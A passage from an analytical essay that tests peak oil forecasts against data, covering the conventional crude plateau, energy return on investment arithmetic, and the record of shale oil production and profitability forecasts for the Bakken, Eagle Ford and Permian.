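Politics can also move the peak. Peak Oil Barrel's original version of the 2022 analysis shows conventional output outside OPEC falling by about 0.05 mb/d a year from 2005 to 2019, while OPEC's output rose by 0.17 mb/d a year. Venezuela accounted for about 78 percent of the decline in world conventional output between July 2016 and July 2018, and its oil industry was collapsing for reasons that had little to do with depletion. OPEC countries have also held back oil they could have sold.

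### What the IEA reports now

*The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates*, an IEA study of about 15,000 fields published in September 2025, notes that there is no single definition of conventional oil. By its count, conventional crude fell from 85 percent of world oil production in 2000 to just under 65 percent in 2024. Adding conventional natural gas liquids brings the 2024 share to 77 percent, but Friedemann's page still gives the share of conventional oil as 90 percent.

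Sixty-five percent of the 98 mb/d produced in 2024 is about 63 mb/d, apparently 7 mb/d below the 2006 peak. Some of that difference reflects classification, because the 2025 report counts nearly all condensate as a natural gas liquid. OPEC also had about 4 mb/d of spare capacity in July 2025, almost as much as the gap between the highest and lowest peaks in the table. Conventional crude has probably passed its peak, but these figures can't show how much of the fall is due to geology.

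Advocates often quote the report's decline rates. After a conventional field peaks, its output falls by an average of 5.6 percent a year, even with continued investment. At that rate it halves in 12 years. Output from the Middle East's fields falls by only 1.8 percent a year and takes 38 years to halve, while output from small fields falls by 11.6 percent a year and halves in less than six. If companies stopped investing in every existing field, world production would fall by about 8 percent a year, or 5.5 mb/d. The equivalent loss in 2010 was 3.9 mb/d.

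These numbers support the advocates' claim that the industry must invest heavily just to maintain output. Nearly 90 percent of investment in oil and gas production since 2019 has gone to offsetting declines. But 5.6 percent is the rate for fields past their peak, and total output can still rise if other fields add more than those fields lose. Michael Levi, an energy analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, answered an earlier version of the advocates' argument in 2012 by pointing out that he could draw on his bank account and still get richer if he was also earning money. The IEA thinks modest growth could continue if investment stays at its 2025 level of about $570 billion.

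### Murray and King's ceiling

Levi's *How Not To Argue That We're Running Out Of Affordable Oil* replied to "Oil's tipping point has passed", an article published in Nature that January. In it, the oceanographer James Murray and the chemist David King, formerly the British government's chief scientific adviser, wrote that production of regular crude had reached about 72 mb/d in 2005 and that capacity then seemed to be capped at 75 mb/d. They plotted prices against production since 1998. Producers had pumped more when prices rose until about 2005, but after that output barely changed even when prices soared.

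Monthly production figures fit that account quite well. According to Resource Insights' *10 years after oil price spike* (2018), production of crude plus condensate was slightly above 74 mb/d in December 2005 and took two years to exceed that level, despite rising prices. It rose to just over 75 mb/d in July 2008, fell by more than 1 mb/d the next month, and took another two years to pass 75 again. Resilience's *Article in Nature* (2012) welcomed Murray and King's paper as support for "what we in the peak oil world have been saying for years".

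Levi at first thought they had misread their source, which gave nearly 82 mb/d of conventional oil in 2008. After a reader explained that they were counting a narrower set of liquids, Levi accepted the correction but still thought it misleading to divide production that way. Scientific American's *Has Petroleum Production Peaked, Ending the Era of Easy Oil?* contrasted BP's figure of more than 82 mb/d for 2010 with the supposed plateau, which is a weak objection if the two totals cover different liquids. Levi's stronger objection was that much of the world's oil comes from countries that deliberately restrain output, so flat production need not mean that producers can't pump more. He also complained that the article ignored tight oil, offshore drilling and the prospect of more oil from Iraq and Saudi Arabia.

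World production of crude plus condensate soon passed the ceiling, reaching 77.8 mb/d in 2014. Energy Bulletin's figure for conventional crude never exceeded 74.2 mb/d, so a defender could say that the ceiling held for that oil alone. But Murray and King had also argued that the economy couldn't grow if oil production couldn't, and that argument required a ceiling on all the oil an economy could use.

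### The undulating plateau

Opponents of peak oil used the phrase "undulating plateau" before its advocates adopted it. In November 2006 Cambridge Energy Research Associates (CERA), Yergin's consultancy, published a report disputing that a peak was imminent. It expected output to keep growing until at least 2030, then fluctuate around a high level for a decade or more before declining slowly, with no sudden drop to prepare for. Four years later the IEA's *Recent policy moves a start but much stronger action is needed*, the press release for its 2010 outlook, applied the phrase to crude alone, with output at just under 69 mb/d by 2020.

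Advocates moved the start of the plateau forward to 2005. In a 2012 essay, Heinberg wrote that crude production had been flat for seven years and asked how long the plateau would last. He conceded that some forecasts of decline from 2005 or 2008 "have proven premature". In 1998, Campbell and Laherrère had already allowed for about ten flat years, but the date they gave for the end of that period had passed by 2012.

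A plateau forecast is harder to refute than a peak forecast because it allows for small new records, whereas any new record refutes a peak. To be testable, a plateau forecast needs a stated width and duration. If an advocate had said in 2005 that yearly crude plus condensate output would stay within 2 mb/d of that year's 73.9 mb/d for a decade, the 2014 figure would have refuted the forecast. A range of 5 mb/d either way would have been wide enough to include the 2014 figure, but it would have predicted very little.

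Without such limits, the word can describe almost any trend in production. Friedemann writes that unconventional oil "raised the plateau" in 2015, although rising production is usually called growth. In a 2013 comment under Hamilton's post, Jeffrey Brown, a peak oil advocate who studied oil exports, described American production since 1970 as an "Undulating Decline", but production passed its 1970 record five years after his comment.

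The claim of a plateau passes a fair test if it covers only conventional crude. Peak Oil Barrel's two trends add up to growth of about 0.12 mb/d a year, or less than 2 mb/d from 2005 to 2019. A yearly average above about 77 mb/d, excluding tight oil and oil sands, would be strong evidence against the claim. So would a long, steady fall, though a fall while OPEC had plenty of spare capacity would not show that geology was the cause.

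### How much the narrow claim can support

Campbell and Laherrère did study conventional oil, and much of what they said about it was right. They wrote that discoveries had peaked in the early 1960s and that companies were finding about 7 billion barrels a year while pumping more than three times as much. According to the IEA's 2025 report, average annual discoveries of oil and gas in the 2020s were about 90 percent below those of the 1960s. They also rejected a US government forecast that oil production would rise by almost two-thirds by 2020. They gave current output as 23.6 billion barrels a year, so such a rise would have brought production to about 105 mb/d. The IEA puts total supply in 2024 at only 100 mb/d, excluding biofuels. Advocates add that tight oil is a more expensive substitute, which was truer in 2014, when American operators needed more than $90 a barrel, than in 2024, when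 they needed about $50.

"The End of Cheap Oil" specified conventional oil in 1998, so Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère did not need to announce a change. Advocates who had warned of a peak in oil generally did, and they can't use the 1998 article as an excuse. The narrower forecast has also led to new predictions. In 2015, Laherrère forecast conventional output of about 73 million barrels per day (mb/d), which was close to Energy Bulletin's later figure. However, the IEA expected conventional output to stay roughly constant, so the result is only weak evidence for his forecast over the IEA's. He also expected all liquids to peak at about 94 mb/d around 2020, which was too low.

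Some advocates have also changed their views in response to evidence. Energy Bulletin's analysis used the data to place the peak in 2016, eleven years later than the date that suited the movement. But no increase in production can disprove a plateau if any increase can be said to "raise" it.

The narrow claim is weakest as a reason to expect disaster. Campbell and Laherrère expected trouble because they thought the industry couldn't develop substitutes fast enough. They were wrong about that. In 2024 natural gas liquids and unconventional oil supplied about 35 mb/d, more than a third of the world's oil. Cheap shale oil may also have hastened the conventional decline. The IEA reports that the price crashes of 2014–15 and 2020, the first related to the shale boom, discouraged companies from starting large conventional projects. Those crashes can't explain why conventional output stalled between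 2005 and 2008, when prices were soaring and there was little shale oil. But they make the later peak look more like that of Pennsylvania anthracite, which lost its customers before the coal ran out.

To keep the original warning, an advocate therefore has to show that the new barrels are worth much less than the old ones.

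## Counting net energy instead of barrels

One way to discount the new barrels is to subtract the energy companies spend to get them. *Peak What?*, a physicist's 2015 post on the blog Do the Math, conceded that shale had delayed the world peak by a decade or maybe two. A reader replied that shale and deepwater oil yield less net energy than the oil they replace, so there had "probably been little improvement, more of an illusion of it".

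The usual measure is energy return on investment (EROI), the energy delivered divided by the energy spent to obtain it. The ecologist Charles Hall coined the term in the 1970s, according to *A Review of the Past and Current State of EROI Data*. He first used it for migrating fish, then extended it to oil in the 1980s with Cutler Cleveland, Robert Kaufmann and others. If a company spends one barrel's worth of energy to produce 20 barrels, its EROI is 20, and 19 barrels are left for everyone else. The share left over is

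net share = 1 − 1/EROI

| EROI | Net share | Barrels produced for every 100 left over |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 102 |
| 20 | 95% | 105 |
| 10 | 90% | 111 |
| 5 | 80% | 125 |
| 2 | 50% | 200 |

A fall in EROI from 50 to 10 reduces the net energy from every 100 barrels produced by only 8 barrels, while a fall from 5 to 2 reduces it by 30. At an EROI of 1, production yields no net energy.

The formula gives a rough check on whether falling EROI cancelled out the growth in production. World output of crude plus condensate grew by about 5 percent between 2005 and 2014. If the average EROI was 20 at the start, it would have had to fall to about 10 within nine years to cancel that growth. Published national figures fell more slowly. *Estimating decades-long trends in petroleum field energy return on investment (EROI)* (Tripathi and Brandt, 2017) cites declines of 13 percent in Canada between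 1990 and 2008 and 17 percent in Russia between 2005 and 2012. *Energy Return on Investment (EROI) for Forty Global Oilfields* (Brandt, Sun and colleagues, 2015) notes that Norway's EROI for oil and gas fell from about 60 in 1996 to about 40 in 2010. That drop of a third lowered the net share only from 98.3 to 97.5 percent.

### Where to stop counting

Estimates of net energy depend heavily on where analysts draw the boundary. *Order from Chaos* (Murphy, Hall and colleagues, 2011) proposed common definitions. Analysts can measure energy output at the well, after refining, or where people use the fuel. As inputs, they can count only the fuel that producers burn, or add the energy used to make steel and other materials, and then the energy used to support labor and services. The paper's standard EROI measures output at the well and counts both fuel and materials as inputs.

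Suppose that refining and delivery use a tenth of the energy in each barrel. A field with an EROI of 50 at the well then spends 2 percent of its output on extraction and 10 percent on refining and delivery, so its EROI at the pump is 1/0.12, or 8.3. A field with an EROI of 10 at the well spends 20 percent in total, so its EROI at the pump is 5. The first field's EROI is five times the second's at the well but less than twice the second's at the pump, though the difference in oil delivered is 8 barrels in 100 by either measure. Tripathi and Brandt report a similar pattern in California, where the EROI of onshore fields fell by 92 percent between 1955 and 2005, from about 63 to 5, but by only 44 percent when refining is included.

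Comparing an old energy return measured at the well with a new one measured at the pump will show an alarming decline even if nothing has changed underground. Murphy, Raugei and colleagues (2022), in *Energy Return on Investment of Major Energy Carriers*, complained that inconsistent methods had led to inappropriate comparisons. They preferred to measure at the point of use, where they put petroleum's energy return below 10.

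Many oilfields also run on their own gas. Brandt, Sun and colleagues modelled 40 fields around the world, from drilling to the refinery gate. The ratios ran from about 2 to about 100 when they counted all the fuel consumed, but some fields exceeded 1,000 when they counted only energy brought in from outside. Fields where operators inject steam to loosen thick oil had the lowest ratios. The model left out the energy used to build rigs and other equipment, so the true ratios would be somewhat lower.

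Advocates are right that old fields take more and more energy to run. Tripathi and Brandt studied five giant fields over several decades and found that their energy returns fell by between 46 and 88 percent. Operators at Midway-Sunset in California eventually injected five times as much steam per barrel, and those at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska processed and reinjected nearly 30 times as much gas for each unit of oil. But a low energy return doesn't necessarily keep falling. The return from Alberta's tar sands stayed at about 5 from 1970 to 2010.

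Estimates for whole industries are less reliable, because many infer energy use by multiplying the money oil companies spend by the energy that a typical dollar of spending consumes. This method puts the peak of the world's EROI for oil and gas in 1999. The biggest international companies then increased their capital spending by more than 10 percent a year, and some of that increase probably reflected higher prices for rigs and crews rather than greater energy use.

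### How much energy a society needs

In 2009 Hall, Stephen Balogh and David Murphy estimated that oil needs an EROI of at least about 3, measured at the well, to sustain a modern society. They counted the energy needed to extract, refine and deliver the fuel. They also counted the energy needed to build and maintain the vehicles, roads and bridges it depends on, reasoning that fuel is useless without the means to use it.

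Hall's group later extended this into a series of thresholds. An EROI of 3 would run a truck, and perhaps 5 would also grow the grain to put in it. Supporting the workers' families would take 7 or 8, educating their children 9 or 10, health care 12, and the arts 14. The minimum of "10 to 14" that Alice Friedemann cites on Energy Skeptic apparently comes from these figures.

The figure of 3 was calculated, but the higher figures are closer to informed guesses. They also fit badly with the arithmetic above. The net share is 93 percent at an EROI of 14 and 86 percent at 7. A society could make up the difference by producing about 8 percent more oil, or by using oil a little more efficiently. It's hard to see why this decline would make it lose both its schools and its hospitals.

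Hall's side reasonably replies that when EROI halves, the energy industry must double its own energy use, and it needs more workers and capital too. *EROI of Global Energy Resources* (2012) argues that when an economy's spending on energy climbs quickly, from perhaps 5 to 10 percent of income, people have to cut discretionary purchases. That happened in the 1970s and in 2008. This is a good argument about rapid cost increases, but it doesn't establish a threshold.

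### The other shale

The worst energy figures for shale are for oil shale, a rock containing a solid called kerogen that must be heated to yield oil. The conservation group Western Resource Advocates published a summary of Cleveland and O'Connor's *An Assessment of the Energy Return on Investment (EROI) of Oil Shale* that says, "There is no oil in oil shale." Their 2011 journal article, *Energy Return on Investment (EROI) of Oil Shale*, put the return at about 1.5, which would leave a third of the energy produced after subtracting the energy used to produce it.

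Even that figure depends on which energy inputs an analyst counts. Producers can heat the rock by burning part of what they dig up, and the return looks much better if the analyst leaves that energy out. *Peak oil and the low-carbon energy transition* (Delannoy et al., 2021) uses a low estimate of 6.4 for mined oil shale, from the same review, and a high estimate of 15.1, from an oil shale company.

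Tight oil is already oil when the drill reaches it, so nobody has to heat the rock. The similar names made the two easy to confuse, which was not just the advocates' fault. Cleveland and O'Connor's article describes a 2007 US Department of Energy report on 27 companies in the "U.S. shale oil industry", a phrase that then referred to the kerogen business. Within a few years, most people were using "shale oil" for oil from the Bakken formation in North Dakota. Readers who had learned in 2007 that shale oil yielded barely more energy than it took to produce had learned something roughly true, but it did not apply to the oil behind the boom that followed.

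Some pessimists did cite figures for the right kind of rock. A March 2012 column in the Falls Church News-Press' series *The Peak Oil Crisis* quoted an estimate that the Bakken's EROI was 6. That ratio leaves 83 percent of the energy, though it is far below the old figures of 50 or 100. A conference abstract from the same year, *Is the Bakken Formation the Answer to our Energy Independence?*, reported preliminary work in which newer Bakken fields yielded far less energy than the early ones in Mountrail County, where production seemed to have peaked that spring. The formation as a whole was far from its peak. Its output passed 1.2 mb/d in early 2015, more than twice what all of North Dakota had produced in January 2012.

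### What the Bakken wells returned

Adam Brandt of Stanford, with Yeskoo and Vafi, published a net-energy study of the Bakken in 2015. They used an engineering model of individual wells instead of inferring energy use from company spending. Delannoy and colleagues report the study's mean EROI as 30.6, with the middle half of the estimates between 24.3 and 35.7. These figures include some processing of the oil. At an EROI of 30.6, 97 percent of the energy the wells produce is left for other uses.

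*Energy Intensity and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Tight Oil Production* (2016) modelled 7,271 Bakken wells drilled from 2006 to 2013, using the same oilfield model as the study of 40 fields and a second model for drilling and fracking. To get the crude to the refinery gate, operators consumed natural gas equal to 1.3 percent of the energy in the crude, diesel equal to 0.2 percent, and very little electricity. In a release from Argonne National Laboratory, Brandt explained that shale wells take more energy to drill and fracture than conventional wells, but are more productive and need less energy to produce and process the crude. Steam-heated fields such as Midway-Sunset, by contrast, need a lot of energy for production.

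Many of these operators had no pipeline to take the gas that came up with the oil, so they burned it off. At wells that flared in 2013, the mean loss was about 14 percent of the energy in the crude. If flared gas counts as energy used in production, the total rises to 15.5 percent and the EROI falls to about 6.5 (1/0.155). That is close to the pessimists' figure, though the match may be a coincidence. Analysts usually treat flaring as waste, since producing the oil doesn't require burning the gas and a pipeline would stop it.

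The modelled wells were early ones, and companies tend to drill their best rock first, so energy returns may well have fallen since. But if the Bakken's EROI dropped by half, to about 15, production would use up the energy of only another 3 barrels in every 100. On this evidence, the extra American oil was very nearly as useful as its volume suggested, although a well with a good energy return can still lose money for its owners.

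### Not all energy is worth the same

The flared gas also illustrates economists' main objection to EROI. In 1982 Hubbert wrote that once recovering a barrel takes more energy than the barrel contains, production will stop "no matter what the monetary price may be". This is true if producers have to use oil to get oil. But if they can use gas that has no buyer, it might make sense to use more energy than the oil contains, because oil can fuel trucks. Power companies routinely make this kind of trade. In the study of 40 oilfields, generating each unit of grid electricity took another 2.4 units of energy, and people buy electricity anyway because it does things that coal can't.

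The 2011 protocol by Murphy and colleagues answers this objection with quality corrections, which give more weight to the more valuable forms of energy. One way is to weight each fuel by its price, but this makes EROI more like an ordinary comparison of costs and revenues, and analysts had adopted EROI partly because they distrusted prices.

Their better reply is that the energy supply as a whole has to produce a surplus. Producers can use energy from gas to extract oil, and energy from coal to extract gas, but a society whose energy sources all returned less energy than they consumed would use up its stores and then stop. This limit is a long way off for oil alone. Oil supplies about a third of the world's primary energy, so the other two-thirds could support its production for a long time if people wanted liquid fuel badly enough.

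### Half the energy by 2050

Delannoy and colleagues made the most ambitious forecast of this kind. They took a commercial forecast of all liquids to 2050, split it by type of oil, and gave each type an EROI from earlier studies. They then made 39 scenarios by varying how fast those EROIs would decline. On average, producing oil liquids took 15.5 percent of the energy in them at the time of writing, and would take 50 percent by 2050. Gross energy from oil would peak in 2034, but net energy would peak in 2024, give or take 6.6 years.

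Friedemann quotes the 2050 figure and concludes that it means "an EROI of 1", since it would take one barrel to produce another, and that the end of civilization is near if Delannoy is right. She adds that he could be wrong, but her arithmetic is wrong either way. If half of gross output goes into production, producers use one of every two barrels and deliver the other. EROI is the two barrels produced divided by the one used, which is 2. Friedemann instead divided the barrel delivered by the barrel used. That ratio is 1, but it would fall to 0 when no energy was left over. Her conclusion does not depend on the error, because an EROI of 2 is already below Hall's minimum for running a truck.

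The paper also reports that the average EROI levels off at 6.7, which would normally mean that producing the oil takes 15 percent of the energy it yields, not 50. Both figures can be true if EROI varies widely. If half the oil had an EROI of 12.4 and the other half an EROI of 1, the average would be 6.7 and production would take 54 percent of the energy. In the model, some fuels do fall to an EROI of 1, the lowest value allowed, and companies keep producing them. A good part of the 2050 figure may therefore come from oil that yields no net energy, which companies would have little reason to produce unless they were converting some cheaper fuel.

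The declines are also assumptions. Ordinary onshore oil and shallow offshore oil, which supply most of the energy, follow a separate model with its own yearly values. For the other fuels, some scenarios have EROI falling by 5 percent a year, which halves it in under 14 years, but Alberta's tar sands showed no clear decline over four decades. More recent work has the same weakness. *Atmospheric carbon dioxide concentration as fuel gauge* (2025) assumes that the energy cost of producing fossil fuels rises in a straight line as they run down, and describes this as probably too optimistic. *Emerging consensus on net energy paves the way* (2023), which Delannoy wrote with many others, makes the more modest and convincing point that most models of the energy transition overlook net energy.

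### The dates so far

Delannoy and colleagues gave a quantity and a date, so their forecast can be proven wrong. They described 2024 as a sign that producing oil would by then take 25 percent of its energy, and warned against reading it as the announcement of a peak. That percentage seems to come from comparing the net peak in 2024 with the gross peak ten years later. At their growth rate, gross output in 2024 would have been about 12 percent below its 2034 peak, which puts the share of energy used in production in 2024 at about 15 percent.

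Net energy is also hard to check because the official agencies count barrels. Friedemann estimated that the world would produce about 850 million more barrels of crude in 2025 than in 2024, an increase of nearly 3 percent. For net energy to have peaked in 2024, the share of oil's energy used to produce it would have had to jump from 15.5 to about 18 percent in one year. That is unlikely, so the forecast's central date was probably too early, though well within its stated margin. Friedemann expects world output to peak in 2026 because of the Iran war and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, but a fall for that reason would not confirm a forecast about EROI.

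The timing of the net peak depends heavily on the starting EROI estimates, which the central date alone doesn't show. The peak came in 2030 with high estimates and in 2017, four years before the paper appeared, with low ones.

The Hills Group, which also derived oil prices from the energy in oil, made a much harsher prediction, which another reader of Do the Math passed on. It said new oil would stop providing usable energy in about 2030. That date is still ahead, but the prediction started from a claim about 2015, that getting a gallon of oil already took about 72,000 of the 140,000 British thermal units in it, or just over half. Brandt's figure for the Bakken, published the same year as the reader's comment, works out at about 3 percent. Delannoy and colleagues, who want people to take net energy more seriously, called a later model with similar assumptions unrealistic.

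## Arguing that shale was unprofitable and would soon decline

In 2012, Heinberg responded to the excitement about shale by arguing that the new oil would be expensive and slow to arrive. He also announced a forthcoming report by David Hughes, a geoscientist who had spent 32 years at the Geological Survey of Canada. Hughes and a few other analysts later made the most detailed case against shale. They accepted that shale was producing new oil but predicted that production would soon decline.

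Peak oil believers argued that shale companies were losing money and living on debt, and that shale wells declined so fast that companies had to drill more and more of them just to keep output level. The two claims are linked, because if lenders stop financing new wells, drilling stops and output falls within months. But in the 2010s, investors lost a fortune on shale while its output rose almost every year.

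### The drilling treadmill

If a field produces 1 million barrels a day and its existing wells lose 40 percent of their output every year, companies have to add 400,000 barrels a day of new output each year to keep production level. If a new well averages 400 barrels a day, they need 1,000 new wells a year.

Suppose they drill 1,500 instead. The new wells add 600,000 barrels a day and the old ones lose 400,000, so output rises to 1.2 mb/d. The next year's loss is 40 percent of 1.2 mb/d, or 480,000, and the gain shrinks to 120,000. Growth stops when each year's loss equals each year's addition:

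maximum output = wells per year × output per new well / yearly decline rate

Here that is 1,500 × 400 / 0.4, or 1.5 million barrels a day. Analysts called this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

If a new well averages 800 barrels a day, companies need only 500 wells a year to hold output at 1 mb/d, and 1,500 a year would raise it to 3 mb/d, even with wells still declining at 40 percent a year. Anyone predicting an early peak therefore had to show that wells would not become much more productive, or that companies would soon run out of places to drill.

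Nobody seriously disputes that output from shale wells falls quickly. Hughes put the first-year drop for a typical Bakken well at 69 percent. The field as a whole declined more slowly, by 40 percent a year, because it included older wells that had already levelled off. The industry still depends on constant drilling. Bell-Hammer reports in *US crude output sets new record in 2025, Permian leads growth* that new wells supplied 2.9 of the 11.3 mb/d that the mainland states produced onshore in 2025.

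### Likvern's Red Queen

Rune Likvern, a Norwegian consultant who had worked for the oil company Statoil, applied this reasoning to North Dakota's Bakken shale in Resilience's *Is shale oil production from Bakken headed for a run* (2012). The 478 wells he studied yielded an average of about 85,000 barrels each in their first year. Wells started in the summer of 2011 produced about a quarter less in their first year than those started a year earlier. He concluded that the area's production, then about 0.6 mb/d, was unlikely to rise much above 0.6–0.7 mb/d.

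Two years later output was approaching 1.1 mb/d. Likvern reviewed his forecast in Resilience's *Growth in Global Total Debt sustained a High Oil Price* (2014). He wrote that he had not expected oil to stay above $80 a barrel, and that high prices and cheap debt had paid for the extra drilling. By his estimate, companies' income after royalties, taxes and running costs had risen from $45 to $60 a barrel. Monthly output had also grown, from 19 to 32 million barrels, so monthly cash flow had risen from about $850 million to $1.9 billion, enough for roughly 200 new wells instead of 90.

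This is the "outside shock" defence from Tetlock's list, and it is partly true. But at the old level of output, the better margin would have raised cash flow only to about $1.1 billion. Most of the increase came from production growth that he had thought unlikely. Debt explains even less, since by his own low-end estimate Bakken companies had borrowed only $2 billion more since 2012, on top of $14 billion. He conceded that wells had improved, but suspected that the newest ones were only getting the same oil out faster.

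Likvern then made a better forecast. He wrote that the average Bakken well needed an oil price of about $80, and that output would probably fall if companies added fewer than about 130 wells a month. Prices collapsed, drilling slowed, and the Bakken declined in 2015. But North Dakota's output reached a record of about 1.5 million barrels a day in late 2019, even though American crude averaged less than $60 that year. If high prices had only delayed the Red Queen effect, it should have stopped growth by then.

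### Hughes's forecasts

Hughes (2013), in *Drill, Baby, Drill*, used a commercial database of 65,000 oil and gas wells. For the Bakken, he assumed that companies would drill 1,500 new wells a year, all as good as those of 2011, until they had used all 11,725 sites that the EIA's figures allowed. On these assumptions, output would peak at 0.97 mb/d in 2017 and then fall by 40 percent a year. He expected the Eagle Ford in Texas to peak at 0.89 mb/d in 2016. Total American tight oil output would reach 2.3 mb/d in about 2017 and fall to 0.7 mb/d by 2025, making it "a bubble of about ten years' duration".

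He also tried a much larger site count, the 39,000 that the driller Continental Resources claimed for North Dakota alone. With 2,000 new wells a year, projected output rose to 1.39 mb/d and stayed there until 2029. The treadmill formula gives the same result, since his figures imply that a new well averaged about 278 barrels a day in its first year. The early collapse in his forecast therefore came from the site count, and the ceiling on output came from his assumption about well quality. He defended that assumption by noting that initial output from new Bakken wells had stopped rising, which he took to mean that companies had already made their gains from better technology.

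By January 2014 the Bakken had almost reached the peak Hughes had forecast for 2017, and the Eagle Ford was 45 percent above the peak he had forecast for 2016. In *Drilling Deeper*, Hughes (2014) allowed for about 32,000 wells in the Bakken and 36,000 in the Eagle Ford. He raised their forecast peaks to about 1.2 and 1.6 mb/d, in 2015–16, and expected all American tight oil to peak before 2020. He acknowledged the change in *Whither Shale Oil?*, an interview published by Resilience, explaining that his earlier forecast had used the EIA's site count and that companies were now drilling the Eagle Ford faster than he had assumed. The new forecast also gave quantities and dates, so it passes two of the tests for an honest revision.

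It did quite well on the peaks of the two fields it modelled. The Eagle Ford peaked in 2015 at 1.6 to 1.7 mb/d and has never returned to that level. The Bakken first peaked the same year, at about 1.2 mb/d, but later went higher. The predicted collapse, however, had not happened by 2025. In what Hughes called his realistic case, companies would run out of drilling sites in the Eagle Ford in 2024. Bell-Hammer's figures show its output edging up in 2025, to 1.2 mb/d, with the Bakken producing about the same.

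Hughes's worst mistake was about the Permian Basin. In 2013 he counted only about 0.1 mb/d of tight oil there, and he dismissed talk of great prospects outside the Bakken and Eagle Ford as apparently "merely hype". In 2014 he looked at the basin more closely. Companies had been drilling there for nearly a century and had sunk some 400,000 wells, and new wells started at no more than half the rate of those in the best Bakken counties. He thought it unlikely that the Wolfcamp, one of the basin's main formations, would yield the 2.64 billion barrels the EIA expected between 2012 and 2040. In 2025 the Permian as a whole produced about 2.4 billion barrels.

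Hughes had made an exception for "major new discoveries on the scale of the Bakken or Eagle Ford", but the Permian doesn't qualify, because he had already analysed it and rated it poorly. His own data also gave reason to doubt that rating. The 2013 report listed the initial output of new wells as flat in the Bakken but rising in all three of the Permian plays it covered, and by 2014 horizontal wells accounted for nearly all the growth in the Wolfcamp. He had judged the basin largely by averages that included older, vertical wells.

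The same method worked well in California. In 2011 the EIA estimated that the Monterey formation held two-thirds of the country's recoverable tight oil. Hughes checked this estimate against actual production and called it wildly optimistic, and about six months later the agency cut it by 96 percent. His 2013 table had shown that the starting output of Monterey wells was falling. Production data can expose a bad estimate when wells are poor and getting worse, but they are much less useful for predicting how much wells will improve.

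### Berman and the Bakken

Arthur Berman, a petroleum geologist in Texas, had argued for years that shale companies exaggerated both their reserves and their profits. In a 2017 Forbes column he announced "the beginning of the end" for the Bakken. He thought the decline that began in 2015 was probably irreversible, because new wells were performing worse and bringing up more water and gas. He said more drilling might raise output for a while but would not fix the problem.

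Within two years the field had passed its old record. His qualification allows for a temporary rise, though that is hard to reconcile with calling the decline irreversible. Bakken output in 2025 was still close to its level when he said the decline began.

| Forecast | Region | Predicted peak (mb/d) | Outcome (mb/d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likvern, 2012 | Bakken, North Dakota | little above 0.6–0.7 | 1.1 in 2014, about 1.5 in 2019 |
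| Hughes, 2013 | Bakken | 0.97 in 2017 | about 1.2 in 2015, 1.5 in 2019 |
| Hughes, 2013 | Eagle Ford | 0.89 in 2016 | 1.6–1.7 in 2015 |
| Hughes, 2013 | All US tight oil | 2.3 in about 2017, then 0.7 by 2025 | 4.6 in May 2015, roughly 9 in 2025 |
| Hughes, 2014 | Bakken | about 1.2 in 2015–16 | about 1.2 in 2015, 1.5 in 2019 |
| Hughes, 2014 | Eagle Ford | about 1.6 in 2016 | 1.6–1.7 in 2015 |
| Hughes, 2014 | All US tight oil | before 2020 | fell in 2020, new records from 2023 |
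| Berman, 2017 | Bakken | already past | new record in 2019 |

The figure of 9 mb/d for 2025 is the combined output of the Permian, Bakken and Eagle Ford regions, which includes some conventional oil.

### The official forecasts were too low as well

Hughes wrote both reports to show that the EIA was too optimistic, but its forecasts of total American output proved too low. In the outlook he criticised in 2013, the agency expected crude production to peak at 7.5 mb/d in 2019. A year later it had raised the 2019 figure to 9.6 mb/d. Actual output in 2019 was about 12.3 mb/d.

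EIA's forecasts for tight oil alone were also too low. Its 2014 outlook projected that tight oil would peak in 2021 and decline to 3.2 mb/d by 2040. Its 2016 outlook projected 7.08 mb/d for 2040, a level the industry passed in 2019. A later outlook projected that output would rise above 6 mb/d and then stay roughly flat after 2026, as companies moved into poorer rock. EIA was making a milder version of Hughes's assumption about well quality.

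Hughes and the EIA largely agreed about the peak of the Bakken and Eagle Ford but not about the decline afterward. In 2014 the EIA forecast that both fields would peak in 2016, at 1.08 and 1.56 mb/d respectively, slightly below Hughes's own figures. It expected the two fields to still produce just over 1 mb/d in 2040, while Hughes expected 0.07. In *2016 Tight Oil Reality Check*, Hughes (2016) wrote that the EIA had overestimated their recovery through 2040 by 42 percent, but he was comparing its forecast with his own, and neither can be fully checked until 2040.

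Two other forecasters did better by expecting improvement. Leonardo Maugeri, a former oil executive at Harvard, predicted 5 mb/d of American tight oil by the end of 2017. Likvern attacked the forecast in *Maugeri Misses Bakken "Red Queen"* (Resilience, 2013). He was right to doubt Maugeri's forecast of 1.8 mb/d for the Bakken, but the national total was already close to 5 mb/d in 2015. After prices crashed, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2016) expected shale output to fall until mid-2017, then regain its early-2015 peak by 2020 as productivity kept rising, despite much lower prices. Output returned to that peak by the end of 2017, so even this forecast was too cautious.

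### Where the money went

The critics' financial claim was much stronger. Deborah Rogers, a financial analyst quoted in a press release for Post Carbon Institute's *Drilling Deeper* (2014), examined 22 shale operators and found that none had positive free cash flow over 2010–13 as a whole, meaning that none brought in more money from operations than it spent on new wells and equipment. Gas looked even worse. Hughes calculated that holding shale gas output level would require $42 billion of wells a year, more than the $32.5 billion that all the shale gas produced in 2012 was worth.

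A company whose wells are all profitable can still have negative cash flow while it expands. Suppose each well costs $8 million and brings in $5 million the year after drilling, $3 million the next year and $2 million the year after that, for a profit of $2 million. A company that drills 10 wells in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third will have spent $560 million by the end of the third year and taken in only $180 million. If it then keeps drilling 40 wells a year, it takes in more than it spends from the fifth year on. Likvern himself found in Resilience's *Will the Bakken "Red Queen" Have to Run Faster?* (2013) that 70 to 75 percent of the Bakken wells he studied would at least break even at $90 a barrel.

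Write-downs and bankruptcies are better evidence that Rogers was right to worry, because they show money that investors will not get back. The accounting firm Deloitte estimated in 2020 that the US shale industry had run up $300 billion of negative free cash flow since 2010 and written off more than $450 billion of invested capital. The law firm Haynes and Boone counted 208 North American oil and gas producers that filed for bankruptcy between 2015 and 2019, with debts of about $122 billion.

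Most of these failures followed the price crash that began in 2014, when oil fell from over $100 a barrel to below $40. The crash was also the fairest test of the treadmill argument. EIA reported that as companies idled their rigs, new wells could no longer make up for the decline of old ones in three of the four main regions, the Eagle Ford, the Bakken and the Niobrara, but not in the Permian. National tight oil output fell 8 percent between May and December 2015, according to EIA. With no drilling at all, a 40 percent yearly decline would have cut output by about 26 percent over those seven months, but companies had kept drilling in their best rock and at lower cost.

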